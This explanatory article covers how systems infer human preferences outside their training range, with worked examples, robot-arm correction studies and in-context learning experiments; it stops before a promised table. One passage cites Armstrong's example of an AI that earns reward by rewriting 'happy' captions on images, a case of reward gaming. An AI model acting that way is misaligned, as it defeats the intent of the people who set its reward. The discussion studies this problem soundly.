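# Can Inferred Values Extend Beyond the Preferences Seen in Training?

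## What it means to infer a preference outside the training range

Preference inference is the estimation of what a person wants from evidence such as their choices, corrections, demonstrations of tasks, or ratings of sample results. Engineers use it because most people can't write down what they want in a form that a machine could follow, though they can usually tell a good result from a bad one. It underlies inverse reinforcement learning, which works backwards from someone's behaviour to a reward that would explain it, and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers train a language model using a score fitted to people's comparisons of its answers. The inferred values that these methods produce are only an estimate of the person's actual preferences.

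A company tests a cleaning robot in a few hundred homes. Some households want the job done quickly, while others want every cup and cable put back in its place and don't mind how long that takes. After a new customer makes a few choices, the robot's software can place them somewhere between these two types. But another new customer works from home with confidential files on the desk, and mostly wants the robot to keep its camera out of the study.

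The software may be able to represent the customer's new target even though no earlier customer had it. It may instead choose the closest familiar preference, such as "wants it done fast", and act as though that were what the customer wanted, which is called silent projection. Or it may detect that no preference it has learned fits this customer, and can then ask, hand over to a person, or do less.

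Silent projection is hard to notice because it looks like success from outside. The customer still gets a profile, and the robot still gets to work. Something similar can happen in transformers, the neural networks behind language models. Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) point out in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* that a model given a task outside its training range may treat it as the nearest task inside that range.

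Whether a system can infer a preference outside its training range depends largely on its hypothesis space, the set of preferences it can represent. If that set doesn't include the preference to be inferred, statisticians call the model misspecified.

### Preferences as weights, choices as noisy evidence

The simplest mathematical picture treats a preference as a list of weights. Describe each option by a few features, numbers that record how fast it is, how tidy it leaves the room, how much privacy it preserves. A person has one weight per feature: positive for what they like, negative for what they dislike, zero where they don't care. The reward of an option *x* for a person *h* is then the weighted sum

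$$r_h(x) = w_{h,1}\,\phi_1(x) + w_{h,2}\,\phi_2(x) + \dots + w_{h,d}\,\phi_d(x)$$

where the φ's are the features and the *w*'s are the weights. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, build a personalised reward model (a model that scores responses, fitted to human preferences) in exactly this form. Everyone shares the features, and only the weights differ from person to person. The features can be complicated functions of a text, so the picture is less restrictive than the word "linear" suggests.

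Nobody can observe weights directly. What a system gets to see is choices, and the usual bridge between the two is the Bradley-Terry model of 1952. In the version that Lambert's book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives, every item has a hidden strength *p* greater than zero, and people's choices are a noisy reflection of these strengths. An item with strength 3 beats an item with strength 1 three times in four. Writing each strength as the exponential of a reward, *p* = *e*^*r*, turns this into

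$$P(x \text{ over } y) = \frac{e^{r(x)}}{e^{r(x)} + e^{r(y)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x) - r(y))}}$$

so that only the difference between the two rewards counts. A difference of 0 gives a coin flip, a difference of 1 gives 73 percent, and a difference of 2 gives 88 percent. Doubling all of someone's weights leaves their favourites as they were but makes their choices less erratic. Economists will recognise a binary logit model, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) remarks, and the fitting works the same way: look for the rewards under which the recorded choices were most probable. For more than two options there is a close relative called Boltzmann rationality, in which the probability of a choice grows with the exponential of β times its expected utility. At β = 0 people choose at random, and as β grows they come closer to always taking the best option.

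*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that this describes people poorly. Some human departures from the best option are systematic, such as framing effects and loss aversion, and some values may not trade off against each other on a single scale. The paper also cites a 2018 result by Armstrong and Mindermann that behaviour alone can't rule out that a person is acting against everything they want, even if the inference method favours simple explanations. Pooling many people's comparisons adds another problem. The economics survey warns that a score fitted to them isn't a neutral "human preference", because it depends on whom the developers sampled and how they combined the answers.

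Each of these can put the target outside the hypothesis space, even if no feature is missing. But unfamiliar preferences are a problem even when all the model's assumptions hold, so suppose that people do have weights and choose as Bradley and Terry described.

### Support, convex hull and linear span

Each of the cleaning robot's customers can be described by how much they care about speed, tidiness and privacy, in that order. Suppose that training covered exactly two kinds of customer: a = (1, 0, 0), who cares only about speed, and b = (0, 1, 0), who cares only about tidiness. The support of the training data is the set of cases that had a non-zero chance of appearing in it, so the only kinds of customer in the support are a and b.

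A new customer with weights (0.5, 0.5, 0) is not in the support, but is the average of a and b and so lies in the convex hull. The convex hull is the set of all weighted averages of the training preferences, where the coefficients are non-negative and sum to one. With two training customers, it is the line segment between them, the points (t, 1 − t, 0) for t from 0 to 1. Software that describes a new customer as a blend of known customers will get this one exactly right.

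A customer with weights (2, −1, 0) likes speed twice as much as a does and dislikes having things tidied. The sum 2a − b produces these weights, but a blend can't contain a negative share of b, so the customer lies outside the hull. They are still inside the linear span, which is the set of all sums of the training preferences with any weights, including negative ones. The squared distance from a blend (t, 1 − t, 0) to (2, −1, 0) is 2(2 − t)², which shrinks as t grows. Since t can't exceed 1, the closest match for software that can only represent blends is a.

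This error matters when the robot chooses between leaving the desk alone, with features (0, 0, 0), and a slightly quicker routine that also tidies it, with features (0.3, 1, 0). For the customer, the second option is worth 2 × 0.3 − 1 = −0.4, so they would rather keep the mess. Under the weights of a, it is worth +0.3, so the robot tidies the desk. A system that allowed negative weights could have described this customer's preferences using only a and b.

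The customer with the confidential files is a harder case. Suppose their weights are (1, 0, 2), so they care about speed as much as a does and about privacy twice as much as speed. Every weighted sum of a and b has a zero in third place, so this customer lies outside the span. Dropping the privacy weight gives the closest point in the span, (1, 0, 0), which is again a.

Suppose this customer is choosing between a fast routine that films the study, (1, 0, 0), and a slow one that keeps the camera off, (0, 0, 1). Their rewards for the two are 1 and 2, so by the Bradley-Terry formula they pick the slow routine 73 percent of the time. The software, using a, computes rewards of 1 and 0 and predicts that they will pick the *fast* routine with the same 73 percent probability. The messy-desk customer and the confidential-files customer also now have the same profile, although they would have quite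 different complaints, and this profile looks no different from that of someone whose values really are a.

Whether a system can reach the whole span or only the hull depends on the system, not on its data. Bayesian averaging can't leave the hull because its best estimate is an average of all the preferences it considers possible, weighted by their probabilities, which are non-negative and sum to one. This is why Goddard and colleagues say that the optimal Bayesian estimator for a given training range can't meaningfully generalise beyond it, and that the best one can hope for is the nearest task within the range. Fitting the weights by regression allows estimates outside the hull. Barreto and colleagues adapt to a new person by freezing the features and running a logistic regression on that person's choices, which allows negative weights. But the regression can't add a feature. If nobody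 in training cared about privacy, the training process had little reason to learn a feature for it, and without that feature the regression can't represent how much the new person cares about privacy.

### Why more choices from the same person do not help

A few hundred more choices from the customer should mostly correct the robot's mistake if its hypothesis space includes the customer's actual preferences. Otherwise, the robot tends to become more confident in a false conclusion as it sees more choices.

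A Bayesian learner starts with a probability for each hypothesis and, after every choice, multiplies it by the probability that the hypothesis had given to that choice. Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, asked where this leads when the model is wrong. Under certain conditions, he showed, belief ends up confined to a particular set of hypotheses. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics*, describe where belief gathers in a much more general setting: near the hypotheses that have the smallest Kullback-Leibler divergence from the truth. For a true distribution *p* and a hypothesis *q*, that divergence is

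$$D(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_x p(x) \log \frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$$

or in words, the average amount by which the truth gives a higher log-probability to what happens than the hypothesis does. It is zero only if the two agree. The winning hypothesis is therefore the one that predicts the person's choices least badly, however badly that may be.

Suppose the software starts with two hypotheses about a customer, equally probable and both wrong. The first gives the customer's choices an average log-likelihood of −0.60 per choice and the second −0.65, so each choice adds about 0.05 on average to the log-odds in favor of the first. After 200 choices the log-odds are 10, or about 22,000 to 1, and after 400 they are 20, or nearly 500 million to 1. Yet the first hypothesis predicts no better than it did at the start. It still averages −0.60, compared with −0.693 for a coin flip, which means it typically gives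 the option the customer chose a probability of about 55 percent.

In an example from Liang's lecture notes *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022), a signal comes up "a" two times in three, but the learner considers only two possible rates, four in five and one in two. Belief converges on four in five because that rate diverges only slightly less from the true one, by 0.049 compared with 0.057 in natural logarithms. A thousand signals are enough to bring the typical odds in favor of four in five to about 2,700 to 1.

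Liang gives another, stranger example, illustrated here with added numbers. Suppose the software allows for only two kinds of customer, one who picks the fast routine 70 percent of the time and one who picks the tidy routine 70 percent of the time. The real customer always picks the fast routine. After twenty choices, the odds favour the first kind by about 23 million to 1, even though such a customer would have only a 1 in 1,250 chance of picking the fast routine twenty times in a row. The software still predicts that the customer will choose the tidy routine 30 percent of the time.

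Berk's set may contain several hypotheses, and belief may keep shifting among them. *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models* (Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin, 2013) gives examples in which belief concentrates on the closest hypothesis only under assumptions beyond the standard ones. The theorem still holds for a short list of hypotheses and independent choices, as in the cases above.

Which blend is "closest" also depends on which questions the person answered. Take again the customer with weights (1, 0, 2) and software that can represent only blends of a and b. If all the choices so far differed in speed and tidiness but not in privacy, the customer answered exactly as a would, so there is no misfit to detect. Suppose instead that every choice set a fast routine against a private one. The customer chose the private routine 73 percent of the time, while every blend predicts the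 fast routine at least half the time. The best-fitting blend is then b, the tidiness customer, because b alone is indifferent between the two routines. The two questionnaires therefore give opposite profiles of the same person. Software that could use the whole span would fit the second questionnaire perfectly by giving speed a weight of −1, and would wrongly conclude that this customer dislikes speed, when they like it as much as a does.

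Detecting a missing preference, where it is possible, takes a separate calculation. Bayes' rule only compares the hypotheses with each other, so odds of 22,000 to 1 don't show whether the winner fits the choices well. One can compare the winner with a coin flip or a much more flexible model, but a poor score is still ambiguous. A perfectly correct hypothesis would also average −0.60 on a customer who takes their favourite option about 71 percent of the time. To tell a missing preference from an erratic customer, one would have to check whether the errors cluster, for instance around choices that involve the study.

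Barreto and colleagues derive a bound on how far a reward model's training error can stray from its error across the whole population, given *m* raters who each judge *n* examples. The bound depends on how much the error varies within one rater's examples and how much the average error varies between raters. Increasing *n* reduces only the first one's contribution, so the bound never falls to zero with a fixed group of raters. Increasing *m* takes the whole bound to zero, at a rate of one over the square root of *m*. This assumes that the raters come from the same population as the future users, so if some type of user has no chance of being recruited, the data will lack their preferences however large *m* is.

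### Positivity and transportability

In causal inference, the part of statistics that deals with what would happen if someone acted differently, the condition that fails here is called positivity, or overlap. *Positivity* (Zivich, Cole and Westreich, 2022) defines it as the requirement that every unique combination of confounding variables that occurs in a population have a non-zero probability of an action. A confounding variable is one that affects both the action and its result. *Causal assumptions*, a set of University of Oxford course notes, writes the condition as 0 < π(X) < 1, where π(X) is the probability that people with characteristics X receive a treatment. A stricter version keeps π(X) at least a fixed distance ε from 0 and 1, because estimates become very unstable near them. If the company only ever sent camera-free robots to homes without children, its records can't show how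 families with children would respond to one. A flexible algorithm will still produce an estimate for those families by extrapolating from other homes. Zivich and colleagues separate deterministic from stochastic positivity, which is roughly the difference between a combination that could never occur and one that could have occurred but is absent from the sample. Collecting more data solves the problem only in the second case.

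*Diagnosing and Responding to Violations in the Positivity Assumption* (Petersen, Porter and colleagues, 2010) reviews several honest responses, such as restricting the sample, adjusting for fewer variables, or asking about a different intervention. It notes that they all move somewhat away from the original question to one the data can answer. People who project silently make the same trade-off without disclosing it. Preferences add a further difficulty, which latent positivity concerns: the combinations that matter may involve things we can't observe, such as a person's reasons.

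Transportability concerns whether a conclusion from one setting applies in another, given what is known about how the two differ. Suppose half the robot's customers in one city work from home, and 70 percent of them choose the camera-free routine, compared with 20 percent of everyone else. Overall demand there is 45 percent. In a second city, 90 percent of customers work from home. If the two rates are the same in both cities, the company can calculate that demand in the second should be 0.9 × 70 + 0.1 × 20 = 65 percent, without running a trial there. But if the second city has also had a scandal about leaked footage, the rates will differ and the estimate will be unreliable. A difference between the training data and the data in use (a distribution shift) therefore isn't enough to determine whether a conclusion still applies. That depends on what changed and what stayed the same, which researchers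 represent with selection diagrams. Positivity matters here too, because if nobody in the first city worked from home, there would be no 70 percent rate to apply to the second.

### What the data leave open

Without an assumption about structure, such as linearity, data support conclusions only within the range they cover.

Suppose a customer likes both speed and tidiness, with weights (1, 1, 0), and every option in training was either fast or tidy but never both. Under the weighted sum, a routine that is both fast and tidy is worth 2, so the customer should prefer it to no cleaning 88 percent of the time. A rival formula, speed plus tidiness minus three times their product, matches the weighted sum on every training option because the product was always zero there. But it values the fast and tidy routine at −1, which gives the customer only a 27 percent chance of accepting it. The rival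 formula is plausible, since a customer might worry that a cleaner who tidies in a hurry will break things. More data of the same kind can't distinguish between the two formulas, so the 88 percent prediction depends on the assumption of linearity.

In the same way, serving customers further from the training customers requires stronger assumptions. Serving the customer at (0.5, 0.5, 0) requires assuming that tastes blend. Serving the one at (2, −1, 0) also requires assuming that tastes extend past the known customers and can change sign. For the customer at (1, 0, 2), no assumption about how a and b combine is enough, and the system needs a feature for privacy and some evidence about its weight.

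The AI alignment researcher Stuart Armstrong described an earlier version of this worry, which he called "model splintering", in the opening post of the series *Generalised models*. People define goals over the features of some model of the world, and when that model is replaced by a better one with different features, the old goals may no longer be well defined. He gave a small example in an AXRP interview, *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022). An AI gets its reward from images of people, where the smiling ones have "happy" written across them and the others have "sad". Once it learns to change the text, it can produce unsmiling faces with "happy" on them. The training images fixed only the *sum* of the weights on the expression and the caption, so putting all the weight on the caption fits them as well as putting it all on the smile.

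The customer with the confidential files has a definite preference that the software fails to find. In *Value generalisation Theory of Change* (2026), Armstrong is also concerned with cases where people haven't yet worked out what they prefer, which the robot example doesn't cover. "Prevent human suffering" is clear enough in ordinary life, but much less clear if someone creates a partial copy of a human mind. There may not yet be a preference for an AI to represent. Armstrong also argues that most alignment failures, from reward tampering to adversarial examples (inputs built to fool a model), are failures to extend goals to new situations. That probably groups too many different problems under one label. The arithmetic above is enough to support the narrower claim that a goal can fit every past case and still leave new ones open.

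The post also points out that any system that acts on inferred preferences searches for high scores, so it doesn't meet unfamiliar cases at random. The search tends to lead to unusual cases where the score no longer matches what the person really wants. Software that has filed the confidential-files customer under a gives privacy zero weight, so any gain in speed justifies any amount of filming. If the quickest route through the flat goes past the open files on the desk, the robot will take it.

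## A robot arm corrected about a feature it does not model

*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) begins with a robot arm carrying a cup of coffee across a table. The person sitting there thinks the arm is holding the cup too high, so they push it down. But the robot has no feature for distance to the table, beyond not crashing into it.

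Like the cleaning robot's software, this robot scores a path with a weighted sum of features, except that the score is a cost, so lower is better. When someone pushes the arm, a standard learner bends the planned path in the direction of the push, to estimate which path the person wanted. It then shifts the weights θ to make that path cheaper:

$$\theta' = \theta - \alpha\,\big(\Phi(x_{\text{pushed}}) - \Phi(x_{\text{planned}})\big)$$

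Here Φ adds up each feature along a path, and α sets the size of the step. Say the robot models only two features, the speed of its motion and the cup's closeness to a laptop on the table. A person who wants the cup lower pushes it down, which also brings it nearer the laptop and might raise the closeness score by 0.4. With α at 0.5, the weight on avoiding the laptop falls from 1.0 to 0.8. Three such pushes take it to 0.4, making the robot less careful around the laptop.

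*Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018), the forerunner of this work, describes the reverse case. A person pushes the arm away from their body, which also lowers it slightly. The robot has a feature for distance from the table but none for distance from people, so it infers that the person wants the cup closer to the table. Keeping a full probability distribution over θ wouldn't prevent this, because the probability would concentrate on the wrong hypothesis that best fits the data.

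### Estimating how well any hypothesis fits

The method starts from Boltzmann rationality, applied to whole paths:

$$P(x \mid \theta, \beta) = \frac{e^{-\beta\,\theta^{\top}\Phi(x)}}{\sum_{\bar{x}} e^{-\beta\,\theta^{\top}\Phi(\bar{x})}}$$

Engineers usually fix β, the inverse temperature, in advance, as an assumption about how consistently people choose good paths. Bobu and colleagues estimate it together with θ. The robot holds a joint belief *b*(θ, β), which it updates by Bayes' rule after each demonstration or push:

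$$b'(\theta, \beta) \propto P(x \mid \theta, \beta)\, b(\theta, \beta)$$

They call β the robot's situational confidence and interpret it as a measure of how well the robot's features can explain the person's input.

In a toy version, the arm can take three paths: one stays low over the table, one swings clear of the laptop, and one keeps clear of the person's body. The robot has two hypotheses, "stay low" and "avoid the laptop". Each gives a cost of 0 to its own path and 1 to the other two, which leads to these probabilities:

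| Hypothesis | Low path | Path clear of laptop | Path clear of person |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Stay low", β = 3 | 91% | 4.5% | 4.5% |
| "Avoid the laptop", β = 3 | 4.5% | 91% | 4.5% |
| Either one, β = 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% |

If someone demonstrates the low path, "stay low" with β = 3 explains it far better than the alternatives. But if they take the path clear of their body, random choice (β = 0) explains it more than seven times as well as either hypothesis does at β = 3, and after three such demonstrations, about 400 times as well. At β = 0 every path is equally probable whatever θ is, so the belief about θ doesn't change.

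In effect, random behavior is now one of the competing hypotheses, so if every θ predicts worse than chance, the inferred β is low for all of them.

Multiplying all the weights by ten and dividing β by ten leaves every probability unchanged, so the method fixes the length of the weight vector θ at one. Even then, β has no absolute meaning, so Bobu and colleagues suggest calibrating the alarm threshold on a few simulated paths. The robot raises the alarm if the most probable β is below the threshold for every θ. It could then stop and ask, or ignore the input and carry on with the task.

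### What twelve people's demonstrations showed

To test this, Bobu and colleagues had twelve people guide a seven-jointed arm by hand as it moved a cup of coffee from a cupboard shelf, past a laptop, to just above a table. The robot's features were efficiency, distance from the table and closeness to the laptop. The software compared 19 weightings of these features at nine values of β, from 0.01 to 100, using 1,500 simulated paths to approximate the set of all possible paths. It allowed no negative weights, so a preference for keeping the cup high above the table would also have been outside the hypothesis space.

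When the participants had to keep the cup away from the laptop, ten of the twelve demonstrations led to the right weights with high confidence. The other two passed too close to the laptop, so the estimate from all twelve together peaked at a β of about 1, compared with 100 for one clean demonstration.

When people had to keep the cup away from their own body, for which the robot had no feature, the robot's belief spread almost evenly over all the weightings at the lowest values of β. Pooling the demonstrations made this pattern even clearer.

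But the result did not hold when the person was moved to a different position. Some participants chose routes that avoided the laptop as well as their body, and the software inferred with high confidence that they were protecting the laptop. This was another case of silent projection, which the software was built to detect. Other participants ignored the laptop and took the shortest route that avoided their body, and the software's confidence in those cases was low. Across all twelve participants, confidence was fairly low, with the laptop weighting slightly ahead.

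The opposite error also occurred. When asked to keep the cup close to the table, most people lowered it gradually. The robot's feature added up the distance to the table at every point along the path, so its ideal path dropped straight down and then stayed there. Compared with that path, a single demonstration looked noisy, and the software could clearly identify the right weights only when it used all twelve demonstrations. The robot had the feature these people cared about, but its designers had defined "close to the table" in a way that didn't match how people move.

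### Learning from pushes in real time

Pushes during a task are harder to handle, because the robot has to respond at once and can't work through every pair of θ and β. The shortcut, which Bobu and colleagues introduced in 2018, is to ask whether the person pushed efficiently. The software works out what change the push *u* made to the robot's features, and then finds the gentlest push *u*\* that would have made the same change. In the notation of the 2020 paper, the estimate is

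$$\hat{\beta} = \frac{k}{2\lambda\,(\lVert u \rVert^2 - \lVert u^* \rVert^2)}$$

where *k* is the number of dimensions of the push and λ is the weight on human effort. Take a robot that has a feature only for the table, and a person who pushes the arm away from their body with a force of 3 sideways and 1 down. A downward push of 1 would have lowered the cup just as much. The squared forces are 10 and 1, so with *k* = 2 and λ = 1 the estimate is 2/18, or 0.11. Someone who really wanted the cup lower might push 0.3 sideways and 1 down, which gives an estimate of about 11.

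To turn such numbers into probabilities, the researchers told twelve people what to correct and recorded their pushes, so they knew whether a given set of features covered each push. The estimates were significantly higher when it did (p = 0.0017). Even pushes about missing features noticeably changed the robot's other features, and a standard learner would have learned from those changes. The new method multiplies the standard update by the probability that the robot's features explain the push, so a push they can't explain has no effect.

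Twelve participants aged 18 to 30, ten of them with technical backgrounds, then tried both learners in person. In two of the four tasks the arm carried the cup too high above the table, and in the other two it held the cup at the wrong angle. For each fault, the robot had the relevant feature in one task and lacked it in the other, so the study included the scene with the cup and the table. The researchers chose the true objective and showed participants the path they should teach. They measured regret as the gap in feature values between the robot's actual path and the correct one.

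When the robot lacked the feature, estimating β led to significantly lower regret (p = 0.001), and the weights moved less during learning (p = 0.0025). When the robot had the feature, the two learners didn't differ significantly on either measure (p = 0.9991 and p = 0.1584), so the extra caution did no clear harm. Participants also reported less unintended learning with β estimation (p = 0.0046), on a scale that included items such as whether they had to undo their own corrections.

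Participants did not rate the robot significantly better at doing the task the way they wanted (p = 0.348) or at understanding how they wanted it done (p = 0.46). This is roughly what one would expect, since the method can only decline to learn. It spared participants some side effects when their push concerned a missing feature, but the robot still could not represent what they wanted. The 2018 and 2020 papers report the same user study with the same statistics, so together they provide evidence from only one study.

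### When some hypothesis fits almost any push

A robot can fairly easily notice that a person's wishes fall outside a hypothesis space of three features. Bobu and colleagues say that perhaps their biggest limitation is that this gets harder with a richer hypothesis space, because a wrong hypothesis may then explain the person's input well enough that the misfit looks like slight noise.

If each wrong hypothesis has a one in ten chance of fitting a given input by accident, and the accidents are independent, the chance that at least one of three wrong hypotheses fits is 27 percent. With a thousand wrong hypotheses, about a hundred will fit, and the robot will be confident in all of them. Five independent inputs would reduce the expected number that fit every input to 0.01. But if the laptop and the person stay in the same places throughout, the inputs aren't independent, and a hypothesis that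 fits the first by accident will probably fit the other four too.

This counts against the obvious remedy of giving the robot so many features that people rarely want anything else. A larger set of features will miss fewer preferences, but the remaining misses will be harder to detect. Input that varies in the right way helps. In the experiment where the software inferred concern for the laptop when people were concerned for their bodies, the evidence against the mistake came from participants who happened to move the cup past the laptop.

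A low β can mean that a feature is missing or that the Boltzmann model poorly describes how this person acts. The method can't distinguish between the two, and more input won't necessarily help, so a low β is best treated as a reason to ask the person something.

### Asking the person to teach the feature

In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2020), the robot requests a few feature traces when β falls below the threshold. To teach "distance from the laptop", for example, the person places the arm above the laptop and moves it away until they are comfortable with the distance. The software assumes that the missing feature decreases along the trace, apart from some noise, so every pair of points becomes a Bradley-Terry comparison. A trace of 39 points, the average in the paper's main experiments, yields 741 comparisons. A small neural network learns the feature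 from these comparisons. The robot then adds the feature to its model and updates its weights using the push that triggered the request.

In three tasks with a real arm, this method learned rewards closer to the truth than a neural network trained on full demonstrations did, regardless of how much data each had. Twelve people without expertise in the method then taught features in a simulator, and their errors were not significantly larger than those of experts (p = 0.0964). But they all had technical backgrounds, and the researchers told them which feature to teach. Someone who feels uncomfortable around the arm may not know where a trace for "comfort" should start. A later journal version, *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022), also uses traces without waiting for an alarm. The person first teaches the features one at a time and then teaches their combined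 reward.

Feature traces extend what the robot can represent by adding a new term to its reward, which widens the linear span by one dimension. A customer could similarly teach the cleaning robot what counts as filming the study, and it could then give privacy a weight.

However, the new feature can only use information that the robot already records, which here was 27 numbers for the positions of the joints and objects and the orientation of the hand. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (Ngui, McBeth and Amato, 2026) tested the original method on a person who wants the arm to avoid a laptop only while it is carrying an open cup. The method learned the same feature for open and closed cups because its input does not record whether a cup is open.

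The researchers also placed a cup next to the laptop, and found that no model could identify which object mattered from the arm's movements. To solve this, they replay the same arm motion while the person moves the laptop, so that only the laptop can explain the difference. One of their models could then learn approximately the right feature. Detection also needs this kind of varied input, but so far the researchers have supplied all the examples themselves and entered by hand which objects were open, hot or fragile.

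### Letting a language model propose features

Some recent methods can improve the weights on a robot's existing features, but they don't add new ones, so if a person cares about something else, that person's preferences remain outside the hypothesis space. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, give each feature its own β and look for features that vary widely across a person's demonstrations. Wide variation may mean that the person doesn't care about the feature or wasn't attending to it, so the robot says which feature it is unsure about and requests new demonstrations. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) uses a similar diagnosis to choose pairs of paths for the person to compare. In *Masked IRL* (2025), a language model marks which parts of the robot's existing description of the world matter for an instruction.

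*Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model to add missing features. The model receives the robot's path and the person's demonstration, identifies the feature most likely to explain the difference, and writes code to compute it. This repeats until the robot's path is close enough to the demonstration. In the simulated experiments, the software measured this closeness using the true features, which a deployed robot wouldn't have. The results therefore show that a language model can often identify a missing feature, but not that the system can detect on its own when none is missing.

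*GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2025) goes further by having a language model write entire reward functions as Python programs and keeping those that best separate expert behaviour from other behaviour. The reward can then depend on nearly anything a program can compute from the recorded state, so accidental fits become a serious concern. GRACE generates more varied data by training an agent on the current best program and adding the agent's behaviour to the examples. But it labels all of this behaviour undesirable without asking anyone, so the added variety provides no new evidence about what a person wants.

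The most developed version for robot arms is FLEX, from *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026). A person watches the robot and types a correction such as "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!" A language model then adds a feature (distance to the laptop), broadens one (to distance to electronics) or drops one that no longer matters. In a simple grid world where the robot needed all three kinds of edit, FLEX scored 0.99 on a scale from the worst path to the best, while Peng and colleagues' method, which can only add features, scored 0.69. The adding step, tested alone, made the wrong edit in 9 of 105 trials. FLEX doesn't estimate β, so it relies on the person to notice that something is wrong.

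For the robot alone, these proposed features are an extension, because its reward had no term for the laptop and now has one. But for the robot and the language model together, they are closer to a selection from a larger set of familiar features. FLEX instructs the model to broaden features using only the objects in the scene description and the properties listed for them. The paper acknowledges that the model's common sense works for widely held preferences but fails for personal or counterintuitive ones. Its study with twelve participants didn't test personal or counterintuitive preferences, because the researchers set the goals in advance and chose ones like keeping coffee away from electronics.

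One of FLEX's scene descriptions lists a laptop as rectangular, metal and electronic. If the customer had the confidential files open on that laptop and told the robot to stay away from it, the model could easily infer that the reason was "electronic". The robot would then keep away from the laptop and the phone, and the correction would seem to have worked, even if the camera could still read the screen from across the room.

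## Transformers that infer a task from examples

The robot arms used features that someone had listed, so anyone could check what the robots could represent, but a trained neural network has no such list. To test whether a network can infer a target outside its training range, researchers need a problem in which they know both the range and the hidden target exactly. The cleanest such problem is in-context learning of linear functions.

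In-context learning is a transformer's ability to learn a task from examples in its prompt, with no change to the network. In the linear version, the researcher picks a hidden weight vector *w*, which is the task. The prompt is a series of pairs (*x*, *y*), where *x* is a random list of numbers and *y* = *w*·*x* is their sum weighted by *w*, sometimes with noise added. The network gets a new *x* and must predict its *y*. If *w* is (1, 0, 2) and *x* is (0.5, −1, 1), the answer is 2.5. For the cleaning robot, *x* would be the features of a routine, *y* a customer's rating of it, and *w* the customer's preferences.

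Such ratings provide much more information than choices do. Without noise, ten examples are normally enough to determine ten weights, and ordinary least squares, the textbook way to fit a line, will find them whatever their values. So if a network fails on an unfamiliar task after 50 clean examples, the failure comes from what it learned in training rather than from a lack of evidence.

### How many training tasks it takes

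In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) asked how many different tasks a transformer must see in training before it can solve new ones. Each task was defined by eight weights, and each prompt held up to 16 noisy examples. They drew a fixed set of *M* tasks from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, trained a small transformer on prompts about those tasks only, and tested it on new tasks from the same Gaussian.

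They compared the transformer with two formulas. Ridge regression, a version of least squares that pulls the weights slightly towards zero, is the best possible method if any task from the Gaussian may come up. If only the *M* training tasks may come up, the best method is a Bayesian average of them:

$$\hat{w} = \sum_{i=1}^{M} p_i\, w^{(i)}, \qquad p_i \propto \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_j \big(y_j - w^{(i)}\cdot x_j\big)^2\Big)$$

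Here σ² is the variance of the noise. Each training task's share *p* falls exponentially with its squared error on the examples so far.

With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer behaved like the Bayesian average: it did very well on the training tasks and poorly on new ones. Yet 64 random vectors in eight dimensions span the whole space, so every new task was a weighted sum of training tasks. As the number of training tasks, *M*, grew, the transformer's error on new tasks approached ridge regression's much faster than the Bayesian average's did.

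The effect of training on more prompts per task reversed at a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks. Below the threshold, more prompts made the transformer more like the Bayesian average, while above it they made the transformer more like ridge regression, even though they covered only the same limited set of tasks. The threshold roughly doubled each time the number of weights doubled, from 8 to 16 to 32. The volume of possible tasks grows much faster, exponentially with the number of weights.

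The network may have blurred together the training vectors because there were too many to memorise, but this alone doesn't explain how well it does on new tasks. Raventós and colleagues tested this by replacing each training task in the Bayesian average with a small cloud of similar tasks, and choosing the cloud width that worked best on new tasks. The transformer still did better than this blurred average.

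### The ideal Bayesian as a limit

Like any Bayesian average, this one can't leave the convex hull of the training tasks. The same is true for a continuous range of tasks, where an integral replaces the sum:

$$\hat{w} = \int w\; p(w \mid \text{examples})\, dw$$

A task that had no chance of appearing in training has zero probability before the model sees any examples (its prior probability), and its probability stays at zero however well the task fits the examples.

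Even when the new task lies inside the hull, the Bayesian average often settles on a single training task. Suppose the training tasks were (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the new task is (0.6, 0.4), a blend of the two. With a noise variance of 0.25, each example adds 0.8 on average to the log-odds in favour of (1, 0), because that task is closer to the new one. The estimate can match the correct blend only while the evidence is still weak. After 15 examples, the odds are typically about 160,000 to 1, and the estimate is (1, 0) to several decimal places.

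Training rewards a network for behaving like the Bayesian average. Above the threshold, the transformers had a higher error on their training tasks than that average would have had, and they could solve new tasks only because they fell short of the optimum that their developers had set.

The limit comes from the prior, not from Bayes' rule. Ridge regression is itself the ideal Bayesian method when the prior covers every vector in the Gaussian. A Bayesian system can therefore handle unfamiliar tasks if its designer gives it a broad prior, but training a network on a narrow set of tasks pushes it towards a narrow one.

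### Training on part of a sphere

The new tasks in that experiment came from the same distribution as the training tasks. Goddard and colleagues set a harder test by leaving a whole region of tasks out of training. Each task was a vector of ten weights with length one, so the possible tasks form the surface of a sphere in ten dimensions. They chose a fixed direction as the pole and trained each transformer only on tasks within an angle φ of it, a region they call a cap. The cap is half the sphere at φ = 90° and the whole sphere at 180°. They trained twelve transformers, with φ rising from 15° to 180° in steps of 15°, and gave each prompt 50 examples. Then they tested every transformer on narrow bands of tasks at increasing distances from the pole, up to almost directly opposite it.

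The geometry determines how well an ideal Bayesian would do on tasks 175° from the pole. As it sees more examples, its estimate approaches the task in the cap nearest to the true one. The last column gives the average squared error from using that nearest task, on a scale where always answering zero gives an error of 1.

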